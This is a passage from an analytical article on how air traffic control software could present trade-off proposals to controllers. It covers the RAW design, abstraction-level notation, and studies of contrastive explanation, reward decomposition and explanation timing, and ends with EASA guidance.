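Lundberg and Johansson tried the notation on an episode from a control tower simulator. The controller reads an aircraft's position and callsign from the radar display, at level 1, and concludes at level 6 that it is ready to land. The system doesn't help with that inference, so the controller has to rely on experience. They contrast this with a prototype for drone traffic, which displays congestion over a city as a heat map. The operator sees the congestion, judges it and can set a limit on it, all at level 4. Without the heat map, the operator would have to estimate congestion from the positions and movements of the drones.

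The Score for SAS123 has ten numbered points, some on the software's lines and some on the controller's.

| Point | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software | Detects the conflict between SAS123 and KLM456 |
| 2 | Software | Compares the separation rules with the goal of efficient traffic |
| 3 | Software | Determines that the best solution needs an exception, and that it must consult the controller |
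| 4 | Software | Sends the request (action at level 3) |
| 5 | Controller | Takes in the request (perception at level 5) |
| 6 | Controller | Decides whether to ask the neighbouring sector (decision at level 4) |
| 7 | Controller | Sends the reply (action at level 5) |
| 8 | Software | Receives the reply |
| 9 | Software | Converts the reply into a choice between the right turn and the left turn |
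| 10 | Software | Changes the route of SAS123 |

Points 1 to 3 make up the first phase of RAW. The second phase falls between points 3 and 4, where a separate process checks how busy the controller is and chooses a moment for the request within a limited window. If there is no suitable moment, the software skips to point 9 and turns SAS123 left without consulting anyone. Points 5 to 7 make up the third phase, and points 8 to 10 the fourth.

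The translation takes place between points 4 and 5. The software sends the request at level 3, as part of solving a conflict, and the controller receives it at level 5, as a question about what the traffic should achieve. The reverse translation takes place at point 9. The controller has replied about an exception to a rule and has never mentioned a heading. If the reply is positive, the software adds a right turn to the route. If it is negative or doesn't arrive in time, the software adds a left turn.

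Nylin and colleagues also consider what would happen without the translation. Point 5 would drop from level 5 to level 3. The controller could spend so long detouring through the lower levels that the software's estimate of how much time the controller needs would be wrong. Later requests would then also come at bad moments.

On the Score, this detour would appear as extra dots and longer vertical jumps. The notation shows clearly where someone has to change levels, but it doesn't measure how hard the change is. The six levels are only ranked, and an experienced controller may get from a radar picture to a judgement about safety in a single glance. Lundberg and Johansson acknowledge that they had not measured how demanding their framework is to apply, or validated it in a complete design cycle.

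Controllers can still look at the radar screen, and Nylin and colleagues expect them to glance at it for an overview. The aim is for them to be able to answer the request without having to gather details from the screen.

The chart leaves out the conversation with the neighbouring sector, because the researchers modelled only the controller who works directly with the software. That conversation has to fit somewhere between points 6 and 7, and it could easily be the slowest part of the process, since the neighbour may be busy talking to pilots or may need to rearrange other traffic first. A designer who used this chart alone to decide how long to allow for a reply would probably allow too little time.

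### A scripted simulation

Nylin and colleagues put the scenario into a real-time air traffic control simulator. Because the autonomous software didn't exist, they scripted its solutions, and the aircraft flew as if they had received its instructions. The simulator, which the draft describes as a "player" for visualising the traffic, gave the researchers a realistic sense of how quickly the situation develops, and they then analysed the situation with the Score. They had no test participants, so no controller received or answered either message.

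The scenario is believable. Nylin also worked at LFV, Sweden's provider of air navigation services, and the controllers on the PPRuNe forum describe similar arrangements at their own borders. But the researchers wrote the scenario, worded both messages and chose the level of every point on the chart. They also assumed that the controller works mainly on goals, and the level 5 request fits better partly because of that assumption.

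The simulation can therefore support the claim that software could send such a request and act on the reply, provided that its information about the traffic is correct. It did not measure time saved, workload or the quality of decisions. Although the draft and the published version rest on the same scripted case, the researchers concluded in the draft's abstract that the approach "should" reduce the risk of stressful handovers and changed this to the more confident "can" in the published abstract.

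### The translation in general

Nylin and colleagues explain the translation only through examples. The general form that follows is not in their article, but it is also built from plans, goals and rules.

The software starts with a plan, such as a right turn. For each goal, it calculates the result of the plan, such as the extra distance flown. For each rule that sets a minimum, it calculates a margin:

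margin = value under the plan − value that the rule requires

A negative margin means the plan breaks the rule. For a rule that sets a maximum, the subtraction is reversed. The software does the same for a second plan, usually the one it will carry out if nobody replies. The table shows this calculation for the two turns, and an asterisk marks each invented figure.

| | Right turn | Left turn | What differs |
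|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: little extra distance | 0.4 NM* | 2.4 NM* | The right turn saves 2 NM* |
| Rule: at least 5 NM from KLM456 | margin +0.2 NM* | margin +0.2 NM* | Nothing |
| Rule: at least 2.5 NM from Sector X | margin −1.7 NM | margin +6 NM* | Only the right turn breaks the rule |

The message covers only what differs between the two turns. It omits the distance from KLM456 because both turns satisfy that rule equally well. The difference between the plans is enough for a goal, but for a rule the controller also needs the margin itself. Knowing that the two border margins differ by 7.7 miles is not very informative. The controller needs to know that one of them is −1.7 miles, because the neighbour would have to grant an exception of that size.

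Let p be the proposed plan and q the fallback. Let G(p) be p's result on a goal, measured so that lower is better, and let M(p) be its margin on a rule. The message contains G(q) − G(p) for every goal on which the plans differ, and M(p) for every rule that p breaks and q keeps.

This also shows when the software has a trade-off to present to the controller. It has one when the proposed plan does better on a goal but breaks a rule, or when each plan does better on a different goal. If the right turn were shorter and broke no rule, the software could carry it out without asking. If the turn were longer and broke the rule, the software would have no reason to propose it.

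The neighbour's reply determines the required distance from Sector X. If the neighbour agrees, the distance drops from 2.5 miles to 0.8. The software then searches for the most efficient plan that satisfies all the rules, and finds the turn to the right. If the neighbour refuses, the distance stays at 2.5 miles, and the same search produces the turn to the left.

Several plans can have the same results and margins. With either a gentle right turn now or a sharper one a minute later, the aircraft might pass 0.8 miles from the border and fly the same added distance. A controller who agrees to the exception has, in effect, agreed to both turns. This is useful if the pilot is slow to respond and the software has to adjust the turn. But the permission must also be tied to one flight, one stretch of the border and a period of time, or the software could apply the lower limit to the next aircraft.

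The general form only works if the software can calculate the results and margins. The draft by Nylin and colleagues mentions two other situations that would suit their approach. One is a trade-off between local and global optimisation, such as a shorter route for one flight that delays several others. This fits the general form because it is a choice between two goals. The other is inconsistent incoming data, which doesn't fit. If two sources gave positions for SAS123 that were three miles apart, the software couldn't tell whether the right turn would break the border rule. It would have no trade-off to show the controller until the aircraft's position was settled, which is a level 1 question.

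## How software can work out the trade-off to present

For SAS123, the software had only two turns to compare. Most planning software has far more plans to choose from, so it must find an alternative worth comparing and work out how each plan affects each goal before it can present a trade-off. Computer scientists have developed several methods for this, mainly to explain the behaviour of robots and game-playing programs. These explanations justify choices the software has already made, but much of the same calculation can be used for proposals, which leave the choice to the operator.

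### Searching for the best alternative

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a method for planners with several objectives. Their example is a delivery robot that should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. It plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the actions available in each situation, the probability of each outcome and the cost. The total cost is a weighted sum:

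cost = k₁ × (result on objective 1) + k₂ × (result on objective 2) + …

The weights determine how much of one objective the planner will give up for another. The method has four steps:

1. The designer models each objective separately, for example as minutes of travel or an expected number of collisions.
2. The planner finds the plan with the lowest total cost and calculates its result on each objective.
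3. For each objective in turn, the planner searches again with a limit that forces an improvement on that objective. Among the plans within the limit, it chooses the one that does best on the other objectives.
4. The software subtracts one plan's results from the other's and puts the differences into a sentence template.

Suppose the robot has three routes and its weights treat one collision as equal to 20 minutes (the routes and weights are invented).

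| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.2 | 15 + 4 = 19 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| C | 12 | 0.8 | 12 + 16 = 28 |

The robot chooses route A. To find a faster alternative, it searches for routes of 13 minutes or less and picks B over C because B has fewer expected collisions. It then tells the operator that route B would save 5 minutes, but that this isn't worth the additional 0.4 expected collisions. No route has fewer expected collisions than A, so the robot reports that A is already the best on that objective.

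A user can check this against their own priorities. At 20 minutes per collision, the extra 0.4 collisions count as 8 minutes, which is more than the 5 minutes saved. Someone who equated a collision with 10 minutes would count the extra collisions as only 4 minutes and prefer B.

The second search also prevents the software from making A look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. Without that search, the software could choose C, which saves only 3 minutes and adds 0.6 collisions, even though B is better on both objectives. The designer still has to decide how large an improvement to require in step 3. If it is too small, the alternative may be so similar to the original plan that the user learns nothing from it.

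Some objectives, such as intrusiveness, have no natural unit. Sukkerd and colleagues assign penalty points for intrusiveness but don't show users the total, which would mean nothing to them. The robot instead reports that it expects to be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. Air traffic software could similarly describe the inconvenience to a neighbouring sector by counting the aircraft that would have to move.

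A weighted sum lets every consideration be traded against the others, which suits goals better than rules. Some planners instead report which objectives conflict, without weighting them. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, a 2025 article by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, describes this as turning a problem with many objectives into one about constraints. A controller might see a message that the short route and the full border margin are incompatible.

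The numbers in the robot's message come from the model that produced the plan, and the template adds no other facts. The message therefore accurately describes the plan as the model represents it. If the model underestimates collisions, both the plan and the message will be wrong.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 106 people and kept the answers of 99. Each participant received a price list for time, collisions and intrusiveness, then judged for each of three buildings whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the route and its results on all three objectives. About half also saw between one and three alternatives, with their gains and losses.

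The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues describe these participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the result because it treats odds as probabilities. Their regression coefficients imply that a typical participant's chance of being right rose from about 68% to 89% when the route suited the price list, and from 44% to 75% when it didn't. Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 points on a 0-to-4 scale. They were about as confident about unsuitable routes as about suitable ones, although they judged the unsuitable routes less accurately.

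This is good evidence that a proposal should include an alternative, since many people couldn't judge the proposed route from its results alone. It isn't evidence for level alignment, because both groups received the results in terms of goals. The participants also had exact prices and could use a calculator, whereas a controller has no exact prices and no time to calculate.

### Keeping a separate estimate for each goal

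In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score the designer defines. For each action in each situation, it learns a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action. If one action has a value of 52 and another 50, the program takes the first, but the two numbers don't show why that action is better.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, recover the reasons by splitting the reward:

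1. The designer divides the reward into named types, such as fuel and safety.
2. The program learns a separate value Q_c for each type c. The overall value of action a in situation s is the sum, Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).
3. To compare two actions, the program subtracts their values type by type: Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).
4. If there are many types, the program reports only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary.

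Suppose a program that manages arriving flights prefers a shortcut to the standard route, with these invented differences in reward points.

| Reward type | Shortcut minus standard route |
|---|---|
| Punctuality | +6 |
| Fuel | +3 |
| Smooth flight | +1 |
| Spacing behind the next aircraft | −7 |
| Coordination | −1 |

The shortcut wins by 2 points. Its disadvantages total 8 points, which punctuality alone can't outweigh, but punctuality and fuel together can, with 9. Without fuel, the advantages would total only 6, less than the 7 points lost on spacing. The short explanation is therefore that the shortcut is better for punctuality and fuel but worse for spacing.

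Selecting by size is risky when rules are involved, because it can leave out a rule that affects the score only slightly. The one point that the shortcut loses for coordination, for example, might mean that it needs another controller's permission. Air traffic software would have to report every breach of a rule, however little it lowers the score.

Reward points also don't convert directly into minutes or miles. The program could divide the 6 points for punctuality by the number of points per minute, but reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, so the result wouldn't be a true number of minutes. The figures shown to a controller would have to be calculated separately.

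The separate values are correct only if the program learns each one based on what it will actually do next, with all its goals combined. An earlier training method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), instead learns each value as if the program will pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that this caused an error in a small grid game with treasure and gold. One step below the treasure, the program walked into a wall until the game ended. It avoided the treasure because taking it would have ended the game, while its value for gold was calculated as if it could still collect some after any other move.

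Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore update every value on the assumption that the next action will be the one with the highest total. They proved that the values then converge to the correct ones if the program stores a separate table entry for every combination of situation and action. Air traffic has far too many situations for a table, so a program would need a neural network to estimate the values, which the proof doesn't cover. The grid game was small enough for the researchers to calculate the correct values exactly, and the networks' estimates came very close to them.

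They also tried the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Near the landing pad, the program's choices depended mostly on "shaping" rewards, which are given for low speed and closeness to the pad to help the program learn, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. This is useful to a developer, but an operator who asked for the program's reasons would get an explanation based mostly on training aids.

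Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University who had no background in AI. Participants watched a program play a simple strategy game, and at 14 points they predicted its move and then saw the move it made. One group also saw bars showing the program's predicted reward of each type, another saw saliency maps (pictures that highlight which parts of the game affected the program's estimates), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, participants described how the program made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

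Participants who saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), and no other group did. On average, participants who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012).

The explanations did not consistently improve participants' predictions. At three of the 14 points, the group that saw both kinds of explanation predicted worst and the control group predicted best. The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though participants had at least eight minutes for each decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a 2020 study of the same two kinds of explanation, in which reward decomposition improved understanding but some participants may have experienced cognitive overload. A controller with 20 flights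 would have only seconds to read the bars, so a short sentence seems safer.

The bars also exposed a fault in the program's estimates of its future behaviour. They accurately displayed those estimates, which included large expected losses from attacking friendly units, but the trained program almost never attacked them. Anderson and colleagues traced the fault to SARSA, a training method whose values include the random moves a program makes while it is still learning. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

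*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later extended the method to many actor-critic algorithms, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates their value. A single value merges everything that will happen after an action, so it doesn't show when each outcome is expected. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) therefore explain an action by its expected outcomes over time. Timing matters in air traffic because a controller would respond differently to a spacing problem in one minute than to the same problem in fifteen.

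### When the planner has only one combined score

Both methods fail if the planner works with a single cost function and has no separate record of its goals. If the robot's planner returned only the totals, 19 for route A and 22 for route B, the difference of 3 could mean that B is 5 minutes faster with 0.4 more collisions, since −5 + 8 = 3. It could also mean that B is 7 minutes faster with 0.5 more collisions, or 3 minutes slower and just as safe. These are very different choices for an operator, but the totals are the same for all of them.

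A separate program can measure a planned flight path's length, estimate its fuel use and check its distance from the border, even if the planner never did. This gives the operator the plan's consequences, which are most of what a proposal needs. Sukkerd and colleagues note that their own calculation can be done during planning or afterwards.

However, the operator may not learn why the planner chose the path. The combined score might penalize frequent turns, which the measuring program leaves out. The proposed path could then look longer and closer to the border than the alternative, with no visible advantage. Finding a good alternative is also harder, because step 3 of the robot's method needs a planner that accepts a limit on one objective at a time.

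A learning program can try to split a combined reward by itself. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did this with the submarine video game Seaquest. The program learned two unlabeled streams of reward, and the researchers had to inspect saliency maps to conclude that one was mostly about refilling oxygen and the other about shooting sharks. That split makes sense to a person, but a learned split is not guaranteed to match the goals an operator cares about. Keeping the goals separate from the start is much easier.

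### Leaving out facts the operator doesn't need

An operator may reject a good plan because they don't know a condition that rules out the obvious alternative. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, look for the fewest facts that would clear up the misunderstanding:

1. The software lists the facts in its model that the user might not know.
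2. It builds simplified models by leaving out different combinations of these facts.
3. The user asks why the software doesn't follow some other plan.
4. The software keeps the simplified models in which the user's plan would work, since the user presumably has one of them in mind.
5. It finds the cheapest set of facts that makes the user's plan fail in all of the remaining models.

Their example is a Mars rover that returns to base before collecting a rock sample. Suppose the user may be unaware of three conditions: the battery must be above 75% for sampling, the storage must be empty, and the radio needs a clear signal. This gives 2³ = 8 possible models of what the user knows. The user asks why the rover doesn't go straight to the rock. The storage is empty and the signal is clear, so only the battery is a problem. The user's plan works in the four models without the battery condition,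 and adding that condition makes it fail in all four. The rover therefore mentions only the battery.

"Abstraction" in this work means leaving out facts, so a simpler model isn't always at a higher level in Rasmussen's sense. In one demonstration that comes closer to his idea, a robot putting away groceries asks a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. It tells a novice that it can't reach the shelf. When an expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom, it explains that the gripper would hit the table.

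How much an explanation can be shortened varies a lot. Sreedharan and colleagues measured the size of an explanation by the number of changes it makes to the user's model. In rover problems with one alternative plan, the smallest explanation needed 3.6 changes on average, compared with 169 for explaining everything. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it needed 51 out of 221, and 136 out of 221 when the user had four alternatives in mind. Searching for an explanation can also be slow. For rover problems with four alternatives, an exact search took 204 seconds and a faster approximate one took 49, both too long for a controller waiting for an answer.

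The software can use the simplified models to show that an alternative won't work. Leaving out a condition never makes a workable plan fail, so a plan that fails in a simplified model also fails in the full one. But a plan that works in a simplified model may break one of the missing conditions, so the software needs the full model to show that its own plan will work.

The method initially assumed that the user knew less than the software but believed nothing false. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) extended it to users with false beliefs, though this made the explanations longer. The extended method still assumed that the user's model contains no kind of fact that the software's model lacks. This assumption fits controllers poorly, since they may have just heard something from a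 pilot or the neighbouring sector.

In their 2021 study, 28 students at Arizona State University played a version of Sokoban with unfamiliar rules. Whenever a student tried an impossible move, one group saw the complete rules and state of the game, and the other saw a simplified version. The group that saw the simplified version finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the other group, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1 on a scale up to 20). With 14 people in each group, these averages are fairly uncertain. The software also simplified the game around a randomly chosen failed condition instead of searching for the smallest possible explanation.

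The 2025 article by Sreedharan and colleagues adds other simplifications, such as ignoring chance events or explaining only the first part of a journey. A simplification is allowed only if the statement being explained remains true. They recruited 180 people online to read why a traveller couldn't reach a flight within an hour, then asked them how the journey could be faster. One group of 30 read the full model (4,596 characters), and another read a version with every simplification (1,493 characters). Those who answered correctly took an average of 394 seconds with the full model and 238 seconds with the simplified one.

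The effect on accuracy is less clear. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a "pretty drastic reduction" in correct answers with the full model, from 22 people to 18. But they had excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed a basic reading check, which left 27 people in the simplified group and 21 in the full-model group. The proportions who answered correctly were 81% and 86%, so those who got through the full model did at least as well. They were also slightly more satisfied with the explanation. The study shows that simplification saves time, and it suggests that designers shouldn't choose between messages by asking people which they like.

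*HEXAR* (2026), a newer design for robots, has ready-made sources of explanation, some for high-level modules such as task planning and others for low-level ones such as navigation. A selector picks the sources that suit the user's question and produces an answer in ordinary language. The information the robot records about itself and makes available limits the quality of the answers.

### Putting plans into words with language models

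Large language models could replace the fixed templates. They can word a plan in many ways and answer follow-up questions, but nothing in how they generate text ensures that it matches the plan, so a message that sounds like a competent controller's could still be wrong.

*SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model for a narrow task in air traffic control. Pilots repeat each instruction back to the controller, and the system looks for mistakes in these readbacks, explains them and suggests corrections. The researchers compared the corrections with answers prepared by people. They had no such answers for the explanations, so they had two other language models rate the explanations for accuracy. The average scores were 4.66 and 4.81 out of 5, and the researchers conclude that the explanations generally match the actual errors. Ratings by controllers would be more convincing, because two language models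 may miss the same mistakes and a high average can hide a few explanations that are badly wrong.

A safer arrangement for proposals would leave the calculation to the planner:

1. The planner works out the differences between the two plans.
2. The language model receives only these results and writes a message.
3. An ordinary program compares every number, unit and direction of change in the message with the planner's results.
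4. If anything doesn't match, the operator gets a template message instead.

This would catch many errors, but not all. In the robot example, the planner calculates that route B saves 5 minutes and raises the expected number of collisions from 0.2 to 0.6. If the language model wrote that route B "saves 5 minutes but adds 4 expected collisions", the program would reject it. If it wrote "saves 5 minutes with a slightly higher risk of collision", the program would accept it because the number and the direction are correct, even though the expected number of collisions triples. The designer could ban words like "slightly", but enough such bans would make the result close to a template again.

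A template is probably good enough for a routine request, such as permission to fly closer to a border, because the designer knows in advance which figures the controller needs. A language model would be more useful when the controller asks something the designer didn't foresee, such as whether the proposal would still work if another flight climbed early. To answer that reliably, the software would have to rerun the planner with the new assumption.

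## Choosing the level and the moment for a proposal

The request about SAS123 suits a controller who is thinking about goals and has time for a question. It would be at the wrong level for a controller who is reading altitudes off the screen, and at the wrong moment for one who is talking to a pilot. In RAW, designers choose the level of the message in advance and keep it constant, while the software adapts the timing to the controller's situation.

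The level stays constant so that requests are predictable. Controllers who always receive requests in the same form know what to look for and what their reply will do. RAW's designers also expect the level at which a person works to stay much the same, so they think it can be set before the system goes into use. But workload can change within seconds, so the software has to judge the timing during operation.

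### The timing window

The software works backwards from the response deadline, called t3. For SAS123, this is the last moment the aircraft can begin its turn and still achieve the intended result. The latest time to present the request, t2, is earlier than t3 by a fixed allowance for the controller to read, think and reply. The earliest time, t1, depends on how far ahead a request is still worth making. The software can send the request at any time between t1 and t2.

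Here is the window for SAS123, with the invented deadline of 14:32 and two more invented times.

| | Meaning | Time |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Earliest useful time for the request | 14:26:00 |
| t2 | Latest time to present it | 14:30:30 |
| t3 | Deadline for the reply | 14:32:00 |

The software has four and a half minutes to find a good moment, and the controller has at least 90 seconds to reply. At 450 knots, SAS123 flies 45 nautical miles between t1 and t3, and the wind or the other traffic may change in that time. An earlier t1 would give the software more moments to choose from, but it would also produce more requests about conflicts that later disappear. In RAW, the controller can set t1 within limits, but the time between t2 and t3 is the same for every request.

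The call to Sector X makes that allowance hard to set. If the neighbouring controller answers at once, 90 seconds is probably plenty. If the neighbour is busy for three minutes, SAS123 will turn left even though everyone would have agreed to the right turn. An allowance of four minutes would cover the slow call, but it would move t2 back to 14:28 and leave the software only two minutes to find a good moment.

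The fallback has a deadline too. SAS123 can wait for a reply only while the left turn is still possible. If the left turn has to begin by 14:31, the software must bring t3 forward to 14:31.

Before sending a request, the software compares the controller's workload with a calibrated limit and waits for a suitable moment. If none comes by t2, it turns SAS123 left without sending the request. RAW's designers point out that software without these checks would send every request immediately and so would be an alarm.

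Staying silent is acceptable only because RAW is restricted to non-critical matters. But flights in heavy traffic would lose the shorter route more often than flights on a quiet night. Suppose the software checks on the controller once a minute from 14:26 to 14:30, and the controller is too busy 70% of the time. If the five checks were independent, the chance that all five would find the controller too busy would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Busy spells last for minutes, so the real chance would be higher. The controller wouldn't know that a flight had lost the shorter route, because no request ever appeared.

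RAW's designers suggest recording when, how often and why the software consults people, since this may indicate how well the whole system works. The record should also include requests the software decided not to make.

### Judging whether the controller is busy

RAW's designers assume that the software can measure how busy the controller is. They suggest doing this with eye tracking and data on how the controller uses the system, but they didn't build or test such a monitor, so they have no error rates for it.

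Both kinds of data are indirect. An eye tracker records where controllers look, but not whether they are glancing at an aircraft or puzzling over it. Mouse clicks and typed clearances show activity, but a controller working out a difficult conflict may touch nothing for a minute. Radio use is a more reliable sign, since a controller speaking to a pilot is plainly occupied.

Even a fairly accurate monitor would cause trouble when the operator is busy. As an invented example, suppose it correctly classifies 90% of busy moments and 90% of free ones. It would still mistake 10% of the busy moments for free ones.

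- If the controller is busy half the time, 10% of the moments that the monitor labels "free" are really busy.
- If the controller is busy 80% of the time, the share rises to 31%.

Repeated checks make this worse, because the software keeps checking until it gets a "free" reading. During a busy spell that lasts for five checks, a monitor with a 10% error rate would have a 41% chance of wrongly reporting a free moment at least once, if its errors were independent. Requiring two "free" readings in a row would cut this to about 4%, but would delay some requests. The requirement would also help less if errors tended to cluster, as they would when a controller is thinking without touching anything.

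People also need time to recover from an interruption. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on how people oversee automated systems. One of these, a 2019 review of automated driving, reported that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they can take over the car. Answering a question about a border is easier than taking the wheel, so the figure gives only a rough idea of scale. If a controller needed that long to turn to the request, 63 of the 90 seconds would be left for the decision and the call. The controller would then have to return to the interrupted task, and an aircraft at 450 knots covers 3.4 nautical miles in 27 seconds.

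### Air, vessel and train traffic compared

RAW's fixed level is based on the expectation that controllers mostly work at one level. A team that included two of RAW's designers later compared how operators work in three Swedish services, in a study published in 2024. The services were en-route air traffic control; vessel traffic service, which advises ships in port entrances and other difficult waters; and train traffic management, which sets signals and switches and reschedules trains.

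The researchers held two full-day workshops with operators. In the first, they and the operators looked for a problem common to all three services and chose a deviation that the operator notices late. Eight operators, all with more than five years of experience, took part in the modelling at the second workshop: three from vessel traffic, three from train traffic and two from air traffic control. They spent ten minutes writing down what they would perceive, decide and do in a prepared scenario, then arranged their notes on a timeline with the six LACC levels. The researchers afterwards refined the placements and drew full Scores.

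| | Air traffic | Vessel traffic | Train traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator missed | A conflict between two aircraft that had come back | A ship that had missed a turn and was heading for shallow water | A signal that still showed red |
| What the operator was doing | Handling another flight's call about a direct route | Taking a call from another ship | Monitoring all the trains in the area |
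| How the operator found out | By monitoring again and checking the conflict display | By scanning the traffic again | The driver of the stopped train phoned |
| What the delay put at risk | Separation | The ship's safety | Punctuality |

The comparison's main finding concerns a layer of work between general monitoring, which covers all the traffic, and handling a single aircraft, ship or train. In this layer, which the researchers call processes in focus, the operator picks out a bounded problem, such as two aircraft in conflict, and attends to it until it is solved. The researchers found that the main difficulty in all three services was shifting between general monitoring and a process in focus, because one person has to keep up both.

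Operators took in most information, such as an aircraft's position or a signal's state, at level 1, interpreted it at levels 2 and 3, and decided what to do at higher levels. The main exception was the conflict display in air traffic control, which provided information at level 2. In a single episode that the researchers use to explain the Score, an operator recognises a pattern at level 3, moves up to level 6 to judge what kind of situation it is, works down through goals and trade-offs to a plan at level 3, and gives an instruction at level 1.

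Level 4, where RAW places the decision about SAS123, hardly appeared in the three Scores. This is partly due to the scenarios, since an operator who discovers a problem late has little room for trade-offs. The researchers note that concerns about risk and trade-offs could appear in other episodes. Train controllers, for instance, routinely balance one train's efficiency against the flow of all trains, because separate safety systems already prevent dangerous situations.

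Eight people and one scenario per service are too few to establish how operators usually divide their time between levels. The timings are also approximate, because the operators described typical events from experience and were not observed at work. But the movement between levels appeared in all three services and agrees with the results of the earlier drone planning task.

This doesn't refute RAW, which is meant for a future controller who has handed the tactical work to software. Today's controller, who builds the picture from positions and altitudes, might find a level 5 request a sudden change of subject. The researchers expect the job to change fundamentally only if software takes over general monitoring, which would require it to identify every kind of problem in the traffic. Until then, people and software would share the monitoring, so a fixed level 5 assumes a job that doesn't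 exist yet.

In the air traffic scenario, the returning conflict had been on the display for four or five minutes before the controller noticed it. If a request about SAS123 appeared in a similar list at 14:30 and went unnoticed as long, the controller would read it two or three minutes after the deadline. RAW's allowance between t2 and t3 is therefore long enough only if the controller notices the request soon after it appears.

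The air traffic controller and the vessel traffic officer both caught the missed problem when they finished a call and went back to scanning the traffic. A request made as soon as a call ends would start a new process in focus and postpone the scan. In these two scenarios, it would have delayed the discovery further. The software should probably leave time for a scan first, even though a workload monitor would identify the end of a call as an ideal moment for a request.

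RAW would also suit some of the three services better than others, because it needs a safe fallback that the software can carry out alone. A train can wait at a red signal, which delays it without making it less safe. In vessel traffic, the officer can inform and advise but can't give orders, and a ship that is off course gets closer to danger during the wait, so a request about it couldn't be left unanswered.

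### What "the operator's level" refers to

If operators change levels within one episode, "the operator's level" could mean at least three things. RAW's designers mention both the level a person is currently working at and the level they mainly work at, which can differ.

- **The level of the role.** For RAW's future controller, this is mostly levels 4 to 6.
- **The level of the current task.** When the request arrives, the same controller may be checking whether another flight's route passes clear of a restricted area, which is at level 2.
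- **The level of the next decision.** Whether to ask the neighbour for an exception is a level 4 question, whatever the controller was doing a moment earlier.

The level of the decision is a better guide to a proposal's wording than the controller's current task. A controller who is checking a route at level 2 doesn't need a question about headings, because the decision about SAS123 is still about a goal and a rule. Wording the request to match the route check would make the controller do the translation that RAW assigns to the software. The current task does affect the timing, since someone halfway through a route check would probably rather finish it first.

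The operator's role is a better guide, but only because it determines which decisions reach the operator. Even a controller who mostly sets goals will sometimes face a low-level question, such as which of two conflicting position reports for SAS123 to believe, and a level 5 message about efficient traffic would not help answer it.

The next decision is therefore the most useful of the three meanings. A designer could list the types of request the software may make, work out what the person must decide in each, and fix one form of wording for each type. Border exceptions would always be presented as a goal and a rule, and doubtful positions as positions. This keeps most of the predictability RAW's designers want, because the same kind of question always looks the same. But it gives up their single constant level and works only for requests the designer has foreseen.

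### Adaptive, chosen and role-based levels

A system could also adapt the level to the operator in real time. It would have to infer what a controller is thinking about, which is harder than inferring whether they are busy. A controller who looks at SAS123 might be reading its altitude or wondering whether its detour is worthwhile, and the gaze would be the same in both cases.

Suppose a controller works on goals 70% of the time and on routes and positions the rest of the time. A message fixed at the level of goals then matches the current task in 70% of cases. If all mismatches are equally harmful, adaptive software that infers the level does better only if it is right in more than 70% of cases. It would also need a further advantage to make up for being less predictable, because controllers would have to work out each time which form of the message they had received. For a controller who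 divides their time evenly between the two, the threshold would be only 50%.

Software that learns from experience might get better at choosing the level over several months, but the controller would be dealing with a system whose behaviour kept changing. RAW's designers leave open how much a system should be allowed to learn.

If operators choose the level themselves, the system doesn't have to infer it. The controller could set a preference before the shift, or switch between two forms of a message with one button. However, a preset reflects what the controller expected of the shift, and changing it takes attention when the controller has little to spare. Controllers also work in pairs and hand over to colleagues. If the executive controller prefers goals and the coordinating controller prefers headings, they may spend time confirming that they are looking at the same proposal.

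A level set by role suits that pair better. The coordinating controller already deals with neighbouring sectors, so the software could send that controller the question about Sector X in terms of a goal and a rule. The executive controller could keep talking to pilots while the question was being settled and, if Sector X agreed, would see only the resulting turn, at level 2. The software could also look for a good moment in either controller's workload.

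This arrangement depends on the roles staying separate. If one person does both jobs, as could happen on a quiet night, the software would have to account for that by merging the two messages. The arrangement also doesn't adjust for experience, so a newly qualified controller and a veteran in the same role would get the same wording, although the veteran might recognise the whole situation from a callsign and a heading.

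### What EASA asks of explanations

EASA gives detailed guidance on this subject in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). The paper sets objectives for "the applicant", the organisation that seeks approval for a system. In Objective EXP-13, EASA asks the applicant to "define the level of abstraction of the explanations", taking into account the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system.

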